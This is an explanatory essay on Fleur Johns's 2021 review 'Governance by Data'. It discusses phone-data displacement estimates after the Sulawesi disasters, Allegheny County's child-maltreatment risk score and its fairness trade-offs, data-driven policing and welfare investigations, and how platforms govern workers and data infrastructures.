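# Fleur Johns's "Governance by Data" (2021): its argument, the research it surveys and what followed

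## What does "Governance by Data" argue?

*Governance by Data*, published in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* in October 2021 (volume 17, pages 53–71), is a review article by the international lawyer Fleur Johns. It is about how governments and international organizations use digital data to govern, often data that no state produced. Johns was then a professor at UNSW Sydney. Sydney Law School welcomed her as its new Dean and Head of School in February 2025 (*Professor Fleur Johns returns to lead Sydney Law School*, 2025). Her University of Sydney profile lists international law and technology as her main field, alongside law and development, diplomacy and legal theory.

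Annual Review journals ask scholars to survey a field for readers who mostly work in neighboring ones. Such an article normally presents no new data. Its author organizes a scattered literature, names the pattern in it and suggests where it is heading, so readers need to check whether the pattern exists. This account relies on the article's public record, which consists of its abstract and its list of 115 cited works. The abstract gives Johns's claims, and the list shows which works she drew on but not how she used them.

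### The older model

Johns begins with a picture long used by legal and social science scholars, in which states govern populations and subjects. Much of it comes from the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, whose lectures of 1977–78 and 1978–79 she cites. Foucault used the word governmentality for the techniques and ways of thinking by which people govern conduct, inside the state and outside it. School timetables and tax incentives are both examples of such techniques.

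In those lectures, "population" is close to a technical term. It means the people of a territory taken as a group with regularities of its own, such as a birth rate or a death rate from smallpox. No single member displays these regularities, and no ruler can simply order them to change. Smallpox was one of Foucault's main cases. Eighteenth-century writers on inoculation calculated the risk of death by age and place, with and without the procedure. A government that has those rates can act on the conditions that affect them and see whether the rates change, so it has less need to command each person. Foucault used the term "biopolitics" for this kind of politics, which is concerned with the life and health of populations.

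The philosopher Ian Hacking described an "avalanche of printed numbers" in Europe and America from 1820 to 1840. In *Data Politics*, Bigo, Isin and Ruppert connect this avalanche to the rise of statistics and demography, and to the census and the administrative register. Johns lists Hacking's book *The Taming of Chance* (1990), in which he argued that readers came to believe societies obey statistical laws because they saw tables of suicides and crimes printed year after year. In a later essay, "Making Up People", he added that categories affect the people placed in them. Once doctors and officials name a kind of person, some people start to live as that kind of person, and others resist the name.

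The census is the clearest example of this. Bacchi (2022), in *The data is in governing through data*, follows scholars of governmentality in treating censuses as "technologies of rule", because sorting people produces the groups that officials then govern. Bacchi cites a study of how the Australian census categorises the population. The political scientist James Scott called the general aim legibility, meaning that the state simplifies a country until an official at the centre can read it.

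### What Johns thinks is changing

Johns's main claim is that the abundance of digital data, and the use of machine learning to analyse it, are shifting the attention of officials in states and international organizations away from governing populations "as such" and toward collecting, analysing and using what she calls "hybrid data repositories and real-time data flows". In machine learning, a computer derives a predictive rule from examples instead of being given the rule.

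A concrete example comes from Pulse Lab Jakarta, an organization on Johns's reference list. It is a data laboratory that the United Nations and the Indonesian government set up together in 2012. Its *Annual Report 2019* (2023) describes a platform for managing information after natural disasters. An alert from a global disaster warning system triggers the platform, which then gathers public tweets from inside the affected area, map and route data from OpenStreetMap and the open-source route planner OpenRouteService, casualty figures that an algorithm extracts from news articles, and Google search trends. Unlike a census, the platform has no reference date, form or single definition of a household, and it changes by the hour. The laboratory also built a dashboard that estimates inflation in near real time from central bank prices and media monitoring of nine proxies, including cooking oil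 and cement. Staff supplied its results to senior meetings at Bappenas, Indonesia's planning ministry.

The inflation dashboard also shows why the words "as such" matter, because it uses state data and Pulse Lab Jakarta judged it by how closely it matched the official index. Johns allows for such cases when she writes that the new practices depart from received models "to varying degrees", and she does not claim in the abstract that the census is ending.

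She adds that much of the new work depends on neither state data sources nor conventional statistical models. These are separate matters, because a ministry can run a conventional regression on phone records or train a neural network on tax returns. The Jakarta laboratory fits her description of sources well. Pulse Lab Jakarta's *Accelerating Analytic Partnerships for Development and Humanitarian Action* (2022) reports that most of the big data sets the laboratory uses belong to private companies, and that in six years it went from relying almost solely on social media to using more than two dozen sources.

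On models, the key reference is a 2001 article by the statistician Leo Breiman, "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures". Breiman pictured nature as a box. Inputs x go in, outcomes y come out, and statisticians disagree about what to do with the inside. One culture assumes a model of how the data arose, for instance

y = a + bx + random noise,

then estimates a and b and checks whether the leftover errors look as the model implies they should. The estimates mean something, because b is the amount by which y changes when x goes up by one. The other culture treats the inside of the box as unknown. Its members look for any function f(x) that predicts y, however tangled, and they judge it by how well it predicts cases that they held back while fitting it. Breiman put 98 per cent of statisticians in the model-assuming culture and thought many of them had ended up drawing conclusions about their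 models rather than about nature. He was open about a difficulty on his own side too: quite different functions can predict about equally well, so a good prediction does not pick out one explanation.

The difference has practical consequences for governments. Suppose an agency wants to know which households will leave a town after an earthquake. A regression might show that tenants leave more often than owners, a finding that officials can publish, critics can dispute and a housing ministry can act on. A purely predictive method gives each household a score, perhaps without any general finding about tenants. The score may be all the agency needs to decide where to send water trucks. But when an agency uses a score to decide who gets a benefit, a person who wants to contest it has much less to argue with, a problem that recurs in the research on welfare, child protection and policing.

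Johns also writes that the "subjectivities" these techniques nurture are frequently not those of choosing individuals. A subjectivity in this literature is the kind of person that a way of governing assumes or produces. Plenty of late twentieth-century policy assumed people who would choose in response to incentives, such as school vouchers or a carbon price. But people have to know that there is a choice in order to make one. Someone whose phone is recorded passing from one mast to the next hasn't answered a question or responded to an incentive, and may not know that the record exists. Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche (2024), in *On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives*, start from a similar observation about digital border controls, where the groupings that algorithms assemble need not match any population of people. Johns's claim about subjectivities is probably the hardest part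 of the abstract to test. It is fairly easy to show that a system takes no account of choice. It is harder to show that the system forms people who do not choose, and people who learn how a score works do try to game it.

The last claim is that digital objects and intermediaries are increasingly prevalent "at all scales". For example, a scrambled subscriber number, a cell tower, a company database and a dashboard may stand between a family that has fled its home and a relief planner in the capital, and each affects what the planner sees. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (Idzalika, Muztahid and Prasojo, 2026) explains that a phone record gives the tower's location, not the user's, and that networks often connect a phone to a tower other than the nearest one to balance the load.

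### Prototypes and the state that learns

Johns had already worked out part of this argument in *From Planning to Prototypes* (2019), an article in the *Modern Law Review*. She takes up Scott's account of maps, censuses and national economic plans and argues that the style of law and development has since changed. Governments, charities and international agencies now hope to draw on immense stores of digital data, and, she writes, "no longer is legibility a precondition for action". They have also adopted business's preference for prototypes over plans.

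A planner forms a picture of the country before acting on it, whereas someone who releases a prototype puts out a minimal version of a policy or tool, watches what happens, and treats the response as the information. Scott's best-known criticism, that planners ignore local knowledge, is therefore less effective against prototyping, because the maker can agree that the first version lacked local knowledge and promise that the second will include more. Johns says that states and international institutions nonetheless "continue to plan".

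The Jakarta laboratory's own record supports her description of the style but raises a doubt about its reach. One of its tools, Haze Gazer, combined satellite images with social media to track smoke from forest fires, and a version went into the situation room of the Indonesian president's office. Haze Gazer then informed a cyclone monitor for the South Pacific, which the staff were turning into a global disaster platform. One prototype led to another, much as Johns would expect. But Pulse Lab Jakarta also reports that its prototypes were never meant for indefinite use in their original form, and that its partners had a "mixed track record" of adopting and maintaining them. Prototypes that no agency keeps running do not govern anyone for long, though a drought-monitoring platform did become one of the regular sources for Indonesia's food security policy.

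The sociologist Marion Fourcade and the legal scholar Jeffrey Gordon make a related argument in *Learning Like a State* (2020), which also starts from Scott and describes a "dataist" state. Scott's officials see the country through categories they drew up beforehand, while officials of the dataist state learn from patterns that emerge from accumulated records. Fourcade and Gordon compare this with the long history of firms watching workers and customers to produce more efficiently, which makes the state's new habits look more borrowed than invented. Their agreement with Johns should not count as independent confirmation, because they thank her for comments on the paper, and Fourcade and Johns published an article together in the same year.

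### An example: phone records after the Central Sulawesi disasters

Johns's list includes a 2019 web post by Pulse Lab Jakarta on how people moved after the disasters of September 2018 in Central Sulawesi, Indonesia. It is a good test of the abstract's claims because it is small enough to follow from start to finish.

On 28 September 2018, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck near the city of Palu. A tsunami followed, and in places the ground liquefied. By 19 October the dead numbered more than 2,100, according to UN figures collected in ReliefWeb's *Indonesia* (2018), and a first round of field tracking had found more than 211,000 displaced people. Such counts require time and access. REACH's *Central Sulawesi Earthquake, Tsunami, and Liquefaction* (2019), a conventional needs assessment, came out in February, more than four months after the earthquake.

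The laboratory worked with the International Organization for Migration, the UN's migration agency, and used records from one Indonesian telecom company. The analysts compared the phone locations of subscribers in the three worst-hit districts, Palu, Sigi and Donggala, before and after the disasters. An interactive map showed how subscribers were spread across the districts, which destinations were most popular, and an estimate of how many subscribers had left home. In its annual summary of the project, Pulse Lab Jakarta reports that phone records can yield a displacement estimate, in a setting where scarce data had slowed the delivery of aid. The summary gives no displacement total. After making the map, the staff took it to a workshop with government, UN agencies and telecom companies, where an open question was who should look after the tool.

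The approach came from the laboratory's earlier work in the Pacific, and a sister project in Papua New Guinea shows it in more detail. The analysts there included only subscribers who normally moved 15 kilometres a day or less, to avoid mistaking regular travellers for refugees. They also calculated each tower's weekly share of all active subscribers on the network, and compared the shares before and after the earthquake. Pulse Lab Jakarta acknowledged that the study's main weakness was having data from only one operator, in a country where neither network reached every populated area.

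How much can that matter? Here is an invented case. A district has 100,000 residents, of whom 40,000 use one phone network, and 6,000 of those subscribers leave after a disaster. That is 15 per cent. If analysts apply the same rate to everyone, they report 15,000 departures. Now suppose that the other 60,000 residents leave at half the rate, 7.5 per cent. Then 4,500 of them go, the true total is 10,500, and the published figure is 43 per cent too high. In general, if s is the share of residents on the network and everyone else leaves at k times the subscribers' rate, the scaled-up figure equals the true one multiplied by

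1 / (s + (1 − s)k).

With s = 0.4 and k = 0.5, that is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the others leave more readily than subscribers, the estimate is too low. With k = 1.5, the true number is 19,500 and the estimate misses 4,500 people. More days of records from the same company would not help, because they would still leave out everyone who isn't a subscriber. McFarland and McFarland (2015), whose article is on Johns's list, call this danger being "precisely inaccurate".

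Damage to the network is another hazard, because a phone that has lost service can look like one whose owner has left. OpenSignal's *4G networks were the most affected by Sulawesi earthquake* (2018) found that 4G service took almost two weeks to return to normal, though there was no complete blackout. Rough phone data may still be more accurate than the alternatives in the first days. In exploratory work with UNICEF, the Jakarta staff compared Facebook's data on population movements after the Palu earthquake with the displacement figures that agencies later confirmed. They found the Facebook data broadly representative and substantially more accurate than the other early and informal data from the first 72 hours.

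Methods have improved since. Idzalika and colleagues, who work on a UN Global Pulse project that builds on the Jakarta research, address the commuter problem. A simple rule counts a person as displaced whenever the phone is away from its home city, which includes commuters on every working day. Their method establishes each user's habits over at least six weeks before the disaster, then counts a user as displaced only if the phone is somewhere unexpected for that kind of user on that day of the week. When they tried it on one municipality in the Philippines after a typhoon in 2025, weekday estimates fell by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Nobody has independently validated that correction. The method also cannot distinguish flight from a family visit, misses people who shelter within their own municipality, and leaves out those who stay put and need help. The researchers therefore call the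 result "potential displacement" and compare it to estimates of excess deaths, which also measure a departure from what is expected rather than count verified cases.

The Sulawesi study partly fits the argument in Johns's abstract. As Johns would predict, the data came from a company and the subscribers chose nothing. But the method relied more on comparison and counting than on machine learning, and the question of how many people had left and where they were was an old one. In the newer method, Idzalika and colleagues multiply subscriber counts by the ratio of population to subscribers. The population figure usually comes from a census or an official estimate. The last step therefore depends on the population that officials had supposedly stopped attending to, and if the census is bad, the phone estimate will be bad too. Johns's claim seems stronger as a description of where agencies now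 look for data than of what they want to know.

### The range of the article

The 115 works on the list cover much more than disasters. About three-quarters date from 2015 or later. The older ones are largely social theory, by Foucault and Hacking but also by Louis Althusser, Pierre Bourdieu, Judith Butler and Gilles Deleuze, whose short essay on "societies of control" appeared in English in 1992. The list also includes works that few law reviews would cite, on whether data science differs from statistics and on how national statistical offices might use scanner prices and other new sources. It has field studies of welfare offices and police departments, and books on race and technology by Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Noble. A large group concerns platforms, including Lina Khan on Amazon and Shoshana Zuboff on surveillance capitalism. Other works deal with smart cities and urban dashboards, and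 with refugees, biometrics and humanitarian technology. Johns wrote five of the works, alone or with a co-author.

This breadth suits a review, but putting such different practices under a single name can make them look more alike than they are. A supermarket price index, a fraud investigator examining a claimant's social ties and a map of phones in Palu all involve new data, but they may have little else in common. The list also contains more concepts and critique than measurements of whether these systems predict well or change what officials do. Readers have to look for those measurements in the individual studies, the most detailed of which concern government agencies that score people one at a time.

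## What does the research show about predictions and automated decisions in government?

Few of the systems in this research make decisions on their own. Most produce a score or a list, and a caseworker, supervisor or police officer decides whether to act on it. In *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) follow such systems through US local government, from when an agency chooses a problem to when it scraps the software. Their review appeared in the same volume as Johns's and is narrower. They trace today's tools to methods that analysts brought to American city halls after the Second World War, and they think the main novelty is how deeply agencies now build such tools into ordinary work. Johns, by contrast, sees a change in what officials pay attention to. The studies she lists give some support to both views.

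The best-documented case is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, staff at its child-protection hotline have seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before deciding whether to investigate a family. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) describe how the tool works in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. They helped develop it, so this is an insiders' account, though an unusually frank one.

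### From a family's records to a score

When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener can look up county records on everyone involved, including mental health care, drug treatment and homelessness services. Reading all of them could take hours, and screeners had no rule for how much each should count, so a father's recent arrest might decide one case and go unnoticed in another. Before the tool, screeners closed 52 per cent of reports without an investigation, and 53 per cent of the children in those reports were reported again within two years.

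The builders began by linking the records, which gave them 76,964 entries from April 2010 to July 2014, one for each child in each referral, with more than 800 variables. They chose to predict placement, meaning whether officials would remove the child from home within two years if staff investigated, because a database can't show maltreatment directly. The first version also estimated the chance that someone would again report a child whom staff had screened out. County leaders never liked this second score, because people re-report families for many reasons that have little to do with protecting a child.

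Choosing what a tool should predict is a policy decision, even when it looks technical. Levy and colleagues give the example of a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that ranks homeless people for housing by how much they will probably cost public services. A young person who costs little now but will suffer for decades could rank low, and a more accurate forecast of costs would not fix that.

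The first Allegheny model was a logistic regression with 71 variables:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + … + b₇₁x₇₁

Here p is the estimated chance of placement, each x is a fact from the records, and each b is a weight fitted to past cases. This is a conventional statistical model, though the county wanted it for prediction. The researchers could fit and test it only on the 46,503 entries where staff had investigated, because nobody knows what an investigation would have led to in the others. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A model that does well on families that worried a screener may do badly on the rest.

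The testing was also flawed. The team had randomly split the entries into one set for fitting the model and another for checking it, so siblings could end up in different sets. Siblings usually have the same outcome, which made the check too easy. The researchers noticed only after the launch. With a corrected split, a copy of the model reached 0.74 on a standard measure, the probability that a child who was later placed gets a higher score than one who wasn't. Guessing would give 0.5. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.77, and the best method they tried reached 0.80.

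About 13 per cent of the children whom the county investigated went into placement within two years. If the random forest flagged the riskiest quarter of 1,000 such children, its measured error rates imply that it would flag 75 of the 130 who were later placed and 174 of the 870 who were not. About seven in ten flagged children would therefore not be placed, and 55 children who were placed would have no flag. An investigation that doesn't end in placement may still have been worth making, but no one should remove a child automatically on the basis of predictions with these error rates.

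Staff see a score from 1 to 20 instead of these probabilities. Each step covers 5 per cent of cases, ranked by risk, so two families who both score 19 can differ more in actual risk than a family that scores 6 and one that scores 10. In the first version, a score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could waive it. The model also does not use the allegation itself. If a caller describes a serious injury in a family with few records, the score may be low, and the screener has to know enough to disregard the score.

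### Poverty, race and what counts as an error

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied the same tool for *Automating Inequality* (2018), which is also on Johns's list. She objected, according to Levy and colleagues, that re-reports and placements measure what neighbors, agencies and courts do, and only indirectly what happens to children. The records also come from public services, so they include parents on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, but not parents who pay a private therapist. She concluded that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied in January 2018 that her account contained "numerous inaccuracies".

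Eubanks's criticism about re-reports matters less now, because the county dropped the re-report score. Chouldechova and colleagues defend placement as a good proxy for severe maltreatment, and point out that hotline staff don't make placement decisions, so they cannot easily make the prediction come true. They also checked for bias by poverty and found no strong sign of it. But that check assumes the placement decisions were right, so if officials remove poor children too readily, a model can reproduce that bias and still pass. The researchers suggest asking which concerns would remain if an oracle could predict every placement perfectly, and Eubanks's would be among them.

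On race, they tested calibration, which means that a given score should carry the same risk whatever the child's group. For an outcome Y, a score S and a group G, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = P(Y = 1 | S = s) for every group g.

The copy of the first model failed at the top of the scale, where officials placed 50 per cent of the Black children who scored 20 and 30 per cent of the White children who did. Relative to recorded placements, the model overstated the risk for White children, the opposite of what many critics would expect. Like the poverty check, this result cannot show whether the placements were fair.

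Even a calibrated model will usually make more of one kind of mistake in one group. Let p be the share of a group whom officials later place, t the share of those children whom the flag catches, and v the share of flagged children who are later placed. The share of never-placed children who get a flag is then

f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

Suppose that t is 60 per cent and v is 40 per cent in both groups, but that p is 20 per cent in one and 10 per cent in the other. Then f is 22.5 per cent in the first group and 10 per cent in the second. A flag indicates the same risk in both groups, but a family that will never lose a child is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first. As long as p differs, f can be equal only if t or v differs. In Allegheny the imbalance was clearest for mixed-race children, who had significantly higher rates of false flags at the cutoff. Programmers cannot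 remove this trade-off, and which inequality to accept is a question for the county's politicians.

### What staff do with the score

Staff in Allegheny often overrode the computer, although many people fear that officials will rubber-stamp whatever it produces. Among 11,157 referrals after the launch, supervisors waived nearly one in four mandatory investigations, and staff investigated more than a quarter of even the lowest-scoring cases. Their decisions followed the score much less closely than the risk rating they had made before seeing it. At a hotline of this kind, staff were also less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk. These findings are good news about human judgment, but they make the careful work on fairness less reassuring, because a fair score does not produce fair decisions if staff mostly ignore it. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*,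 Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers were far more likely to order an investigation, even after controlling for the score.

Caseworkers can also change what they enter into the computer. Raso (2017), in *Displacement as Regulation*, used qualitative research to study how front-line staff made decisions in Ontario Works, a Canadian welfare program. New case-management software had turned much of their job into data entry. The caseworkers learned which entries led to which results, and chose those that brought the outcome closer to their own reading of the client's needs and the law. Colleagues knew about this, but managers, auditors and benefit recipients could not see it.

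Ontario Works was not using machine learning here, and the abstract of Raso's article doesn't establish how common the practice was. The finding still matters for later systems. According to The Monitor's *Centralize, digitize, privatize*, Ontario planned monthly reviews in which software would use detailed client data and credit reports to identify people whose eligibility had probably changed. If caseworkers had adjusted some of the client data to get a sensible result from the old program, the new software would treat their workarounds as facts about clients.

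### Police stops and welfare tips

For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), the sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years studying the Los Angeles Police Department. She interviewed and observed 75 people, returned to 31 of them, and rode along in patrol cars. One program, Operation LASER, ranked "chronic offenders" by points. A person got five points each for a violent criminal history, known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every police contact added one point.

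That last rule creates a loop, because officers looked for people with high totals, stopped them for jaywalking or a missed turn signal, and filled in a contact card, which raised the total. Suppose two men start with ten points each, and officers stop one of them every two weeks but never stop the other. After a year, if points do not lapse, the first man has 36 points and the second still has ten, though neither has committed a new crime. The points were partly a legal precaution, since an officer told Brayne that the department wanted to avoid appearing to target people by race or to simply keep a list of gang associates.

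Still, Brayne considers the points mostly a numerical version of what police already did. She says the same of PredPol, a program that marked boxes on a map where crime was likely. Many officers dismissed its printouts because they "already knew" where the crime was. Brayne found larger changes in the data police could collect and search. Palantir software let officers search previously separate databases together and draw a suspect's network of relatives, cars and phone numbers. Plate readers photographed every passing car. Police data therefore included people who had never met a police officer. Staff were also trying to get customer records from pizza chains. Johns's phrase "hybrid data repositories" describes this combined data better than it describes the risk scores.

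Some of the data clearly helped police. Detectives investigating a body left in a remote place found three license plates in the camera records for the relevant hours, and one led to an arrest. But Brayne studied how police used the data and did not measure whether crime fell. Her findings are also dated. The department ended LASER in 2019, after its inspector general found inconsistencies in how officers chose and tracked people, and it dropped PredPol the next year.

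Welfare fraud investigators work with much simpler data. Headworth (2019) describes state units that investigate recipients of SNAP, the US food-assistance program. These units opened nearly one million investigations in 2016. Investigators take tips from former partners and neighbors and read public Facebook posts to find out who lives with whom. They also chat with people who know the recipient, without explaining why. States may keep 35 per cent of the federal money they recover as fraud, but only 20 per cent of what they recover from overpayments without proven fraud. Staff evaluations also depend on completed cases. Headworth's later book, *Policing Welfare* (2021), shows how fraud workers identify cases, investigate them, determine charges and present evidence in hearings.

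This case involves no predictive model, and it seems a stretch to call it a new way of governing. Facebook made the search less visible, since a neighbor at least knows that someone asked. Poor people depend on friends and relatives to get by, and Headworth's main worry is that investigators turn those ties into evidence. Brayne raises a similar worry about hospitals, banks and schools, which people may avoid if they think the police can see the records. Neither Headworth nor Brayne measured how many people stay away because of the systems they describe.

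### The case for the tools, and later evidence

The strongest argument for risk scores is that people judge risk poorly without them. Chouldechova and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical predictions generally beat expert ones, and a study in which staff were more likely to investigate Black children even at lower levels of risk. After a child dies, screeners may overreact to the next few calls. In Allegheny, reviews of critical incidents found many children who had been reported repeatedly. Each decision to close a report was defensible alone, but the full history pointed to a need for help. A tool that shows busy screeners that history could prevent some of these cases. A county can also audit a formula or apply one threshold to everyone, which is difficult with the private judgments of several dozen employees.

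Allegheny County began using a second version of its tool for screening child maltreatment hotline calls in December 2018, according to its Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince assessed the first version in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). They found a moderate gain in accuracy among children whom staff chose to investigate, a small loss among those whom staff screened out, and no large change in consistency between screeners. These results are less encouraging than a county official's earlier comment to *Nature* that screeners seemed to be treating similar cases more alike.

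The county has kept the tool and commissioned a second evaluation from the same Stanford researchers. In an overview of that work, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that staff must investigate referrals that Pennsylvania classes as child protective services. The score therefore informs decisions about the other class, general protective services, where staff can choose whether to investigate. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool disadvantaged families with disabilities.

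Better research designs have arrived only recently. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, in *Better Together?* (2025), ran a randomized trial with a different child-protection agency and found fewer hospitalizations for child injuries when staff had access to a score. I think one trial in one agency leaves a lot open, but injuries are much closer to what people care about than placements are. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, use a technical constraint in another large county's case system that gave staff scores for some cases and not others. They still describe the evidence on real-world practice as limited.

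### Three legal objections

In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron write that the power of unelected agencies is usually justified by their expertise and their ability to adapt to new circumstances. They argue that an agency gives up this justification when it hands its judgment to software it cannot explain. They would keep tools that strengthen an agency's expertise rather than ban the technology. By that standard Allegheny does fairly well, since its staff kept their discretion and its leaders learned more about decisions that used to be opaque. Ontario does worse, because its caseworkers supplied the flexibility but had to hide it from the people in charge.

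In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), Frank Pasquale argues that due process and appeals require a responsible person to explain a decision in language that the affected person can answer. This is persuasive when someone has lost a benefit, but less clearly so when an agency is deciding whether to investigate a family after a hotline call. Officials can also invent tidy explanations afterwards. Pasquale could reply that a person can at least cross-examine the official who gives the explanation, and Chouldechova and colleagues concede that even a simple model shows only correlations, not causes. Gilman, a law professor who runs a legal clinic, argues more broadly that due process, privacy and discrimination law developed to restrain human officials and cannot by themselves control systems of this scale. She wants welfare agencies to stop presuming fraud first.

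Karen Yeung, co-editor of *Algorithmic Regulation* (2019), which Johns also lists, has since called the wider trend the "New Public Analytics". The name echoes New Public Management, the earlier movement that brought business methods and outside contractors into government. *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019), by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, examines these contractors. The US Constitution mostly binds governments, so a company that sells a faulty benefits system may escape a constitutional claim while the agency argues that it never understood the product. Crawford and Schultz want courts to treat such vendors as part of the state when they perform a public function, act under government compulsion or take part in the decision with the agency.

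The proposal would close a gap, but a claimant would still have to prove a constitutional violation, and an inaccurate score doesn't always violate the constitution. The proposal would also do little about secrecy before a lawsuit. Levy and colleagues report that agencies sometimes cannot answer a public-records request because the vendor never gave them the information, and that the rules on public reasoning for other policy decisions often don't cover procurement. An agency that wants to be able to explain its system needs to secure access to the data and design when it signs the contract.

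## How do platforms and data infrastructures govern, and what could law do about it?

Companies also govern people with no agency in between. A platform is a digital service that connects groups of users and sets the terms on which they deal with each other, as Uber does for drivers and passengers. Users who dislike the terms can leave, which a welfare claimant usually can't do, but someone who earns most of their income on the platform would lose that income by leaving.

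### How a platform governs its workers

Remote gig work is a good case of platform governance because workers and clients rarely meet, so nearly everything between them goes through the platform. *Networked but Commodified* (Wood, Graham and colleagues, 2019), an article on Johns's list, draws on interviews with 125 workers in six countries of Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and a survey of 656. The workers did jobs such as transcription and data entry, mostly for clients in richer countries.

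The company that runs the platform first sets the terms of access. Workers join as self-employed contractors, which in practice puts them beyond the labor laws of their own countries. The company typically takes a fee of 10 to 25 per cent, and one large platform told clients they could end a worker's contract at any time without notice.

Once work begins, the largest platforms let clients see screenshots from the worker's computer and logs of mouse and keyboard activity. Some workers get around this monitoring. In *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (2018), a companion study by the same researchers, a Kenyan worker explained that the screenshot was taken once in each ten-minute block, which left him nine minutes for other things, and a worker in the Philippines watched YouTube on a second screen.

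Ratings control people more effectively. Software combines the ratings from a worker's earlier clients into a score that later clients see, and work goes to those who already have high scores, so newcomers struggle. In April 2016 the largest platform in the countries studied had 1,775,500 worker profiles worldwide, but only about one in nine had ever billed an hour or earned a dollar. The workers in the survey spent an average of 16 unpaid hours a week looking and applying for jobs.

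Workers also adapt to the scores. A third of those surveyed had passed work on to someone else in the previous week. People with excellent ratings win more jobs than they can do, so they hire unrated workers, friends or relatives. The client may then be rating the work of several people under one account. This fits Johns's point about digital intermediaries well. It fits less well with her claim that the new techniques frequently don't nurture individuals who choose, because these workers choose tasks, bid for them and work to raise their scores. Many valued the autonomy, though Wood and colleagues also found low pay, isolation and exhaustion.

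Finally, the company changes the rules as it learns. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and Datta (2025) worked with drivers and union organizers to analyze 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers in the UK, before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the price of each trip. Afterwards the drivers' pay fell and Uber's cut rose. Drivers waited longer for jobs, their pay was harder to predict, and the gap between the best and worst paid grew. Drivers who join a project with union organizers may not be typical, and a before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes in the market. Still, the dataset is large, and drivers could not have worked out most of this from their own trips. *Data and Democracy*, the Knight Institute's introduction to a series on data and self-government, contrasts an ordinary cab, where driver and passenger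 knew roughly the same things about the route, with Uber, whose app collects extensive data and shows little of it to either of them.

### Beyond the platform's own users

A data infrastructure is the hardware, software, standards, contracts and organizations through which people collect, store and share data. In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen explains how platform companies extended their data infrastructures across the internet. She draws part of this explanation from her chapter on "infrastructure stacks" in *Global Governance by Data* (2026), a volume Johns edited with Gavin Sullivan and Dimitri Van Den Meerssche. In a stack, each layer of infrastructure depends on the ones beneath it.

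A small developer making a weather app may need a map, a login button and some advertising. Platform companies offer ready-made software kits for these. Through the kits, the companies collect data about the app's users, add it to profiles in their own data centers, and send back personalized content. Data brokers also get permission to put their own kits into popular apps. Someone using the weather app may therefore be dealing with several companies without knowing they are involved.

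Cohen borrows the phrase "transparent to use" for infrastructure so familiar that people notice it only when it breaks. This is nearly the opposite of what lawyers mean by transparency. She also thinks control of data can be more flexible than control of physical things. A road's owner controls traffic on that road, but a company with the mapping data can redirect drivers across a whole city and favor some destinations over others. Amazon and Alibaba used their commercial and logistical data to reorganize how goods move, and built new hubs and delivery fleets to support the changes. Governments also come to depend on these arrangements. For example, a relief agency that uses phone records to count displaced people is limited to the records a company chose to keep.

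### Where the power comes from

The best-known answer is "surveillance capitalism", Zuboff's (2019) name for an economy in which companies claim private experience as raw material, turn it into data about behavior, and sell predictions made from the data. Broca (2019) explains that, in Zuboff's argument, companies compete to make more certain predictions, and the surest way to predict what people will do is to get them to do it. The example is Pokémon Go, a phone game that steered players toward particular places.

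Johns reviewed Zuboff's book in *"Surveillance capitalism" and the angst of the petit sovereign* (2020). She thought it was a good critical guide to what drives the platform economy, but that it failed as political economy or social theory for the "new frontier of power" in its subtitle. The "petit sovereign" is presumably the individual who expects to rule over their own life. Broca likewise traces Zuboff's criticism to liberal values such as individual freedom. If this reading of the title is right, Johns's objection fits her later claim about subjectivities, that governance by data often has little to do with the choosing individual Zuboff wants to rescue. A plainer problem with Zuboff's account is that high profits are weak evidence that behavior modification works, because a company that predicts clicks slightly better than its rivals can make a great deal of money without controlling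 anybody.

Cohen and the Columbia law professor Katharina Pistor start from law instead. In *Between Truth and Power* (2019), Cohen argues that when people hand over data in return for access to a service, the company ends up with something close to property, though no statute says so. Contract terms permit the company to collect the data, and secrecy keeps others from using it. American law has strengthened that secrecy. The Knight Institute describes *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets could be property that the Constitution protects against government taking. Some lower courts then read the case broadly and used it against laws that would have made public the contents of cigarettes or fracking liquids. On this account, companies' power over data comes partly from legal choices that courts and legislatures could reverse.

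Pistor's *The Code of Capital* (2019) shows how lawyers use property, contract, trust and corporate law to turn assets into durable wealth. She expected data to be another such asset but changed her mind. At *Rethinking Data in the Platform World*, a 2021 seminar held by the Australian research center ADM+S, she said that companies make money from data through control rather than market exchange. They learn to predict what people will do and use this knowledge against them. She noted that most US courts have rejected individuals' property claims over their data, reasoning that one person's records are worth little by themselves. Cohen sees something like property forming around data, whereas Pistor thinks companies can profit from control without it.

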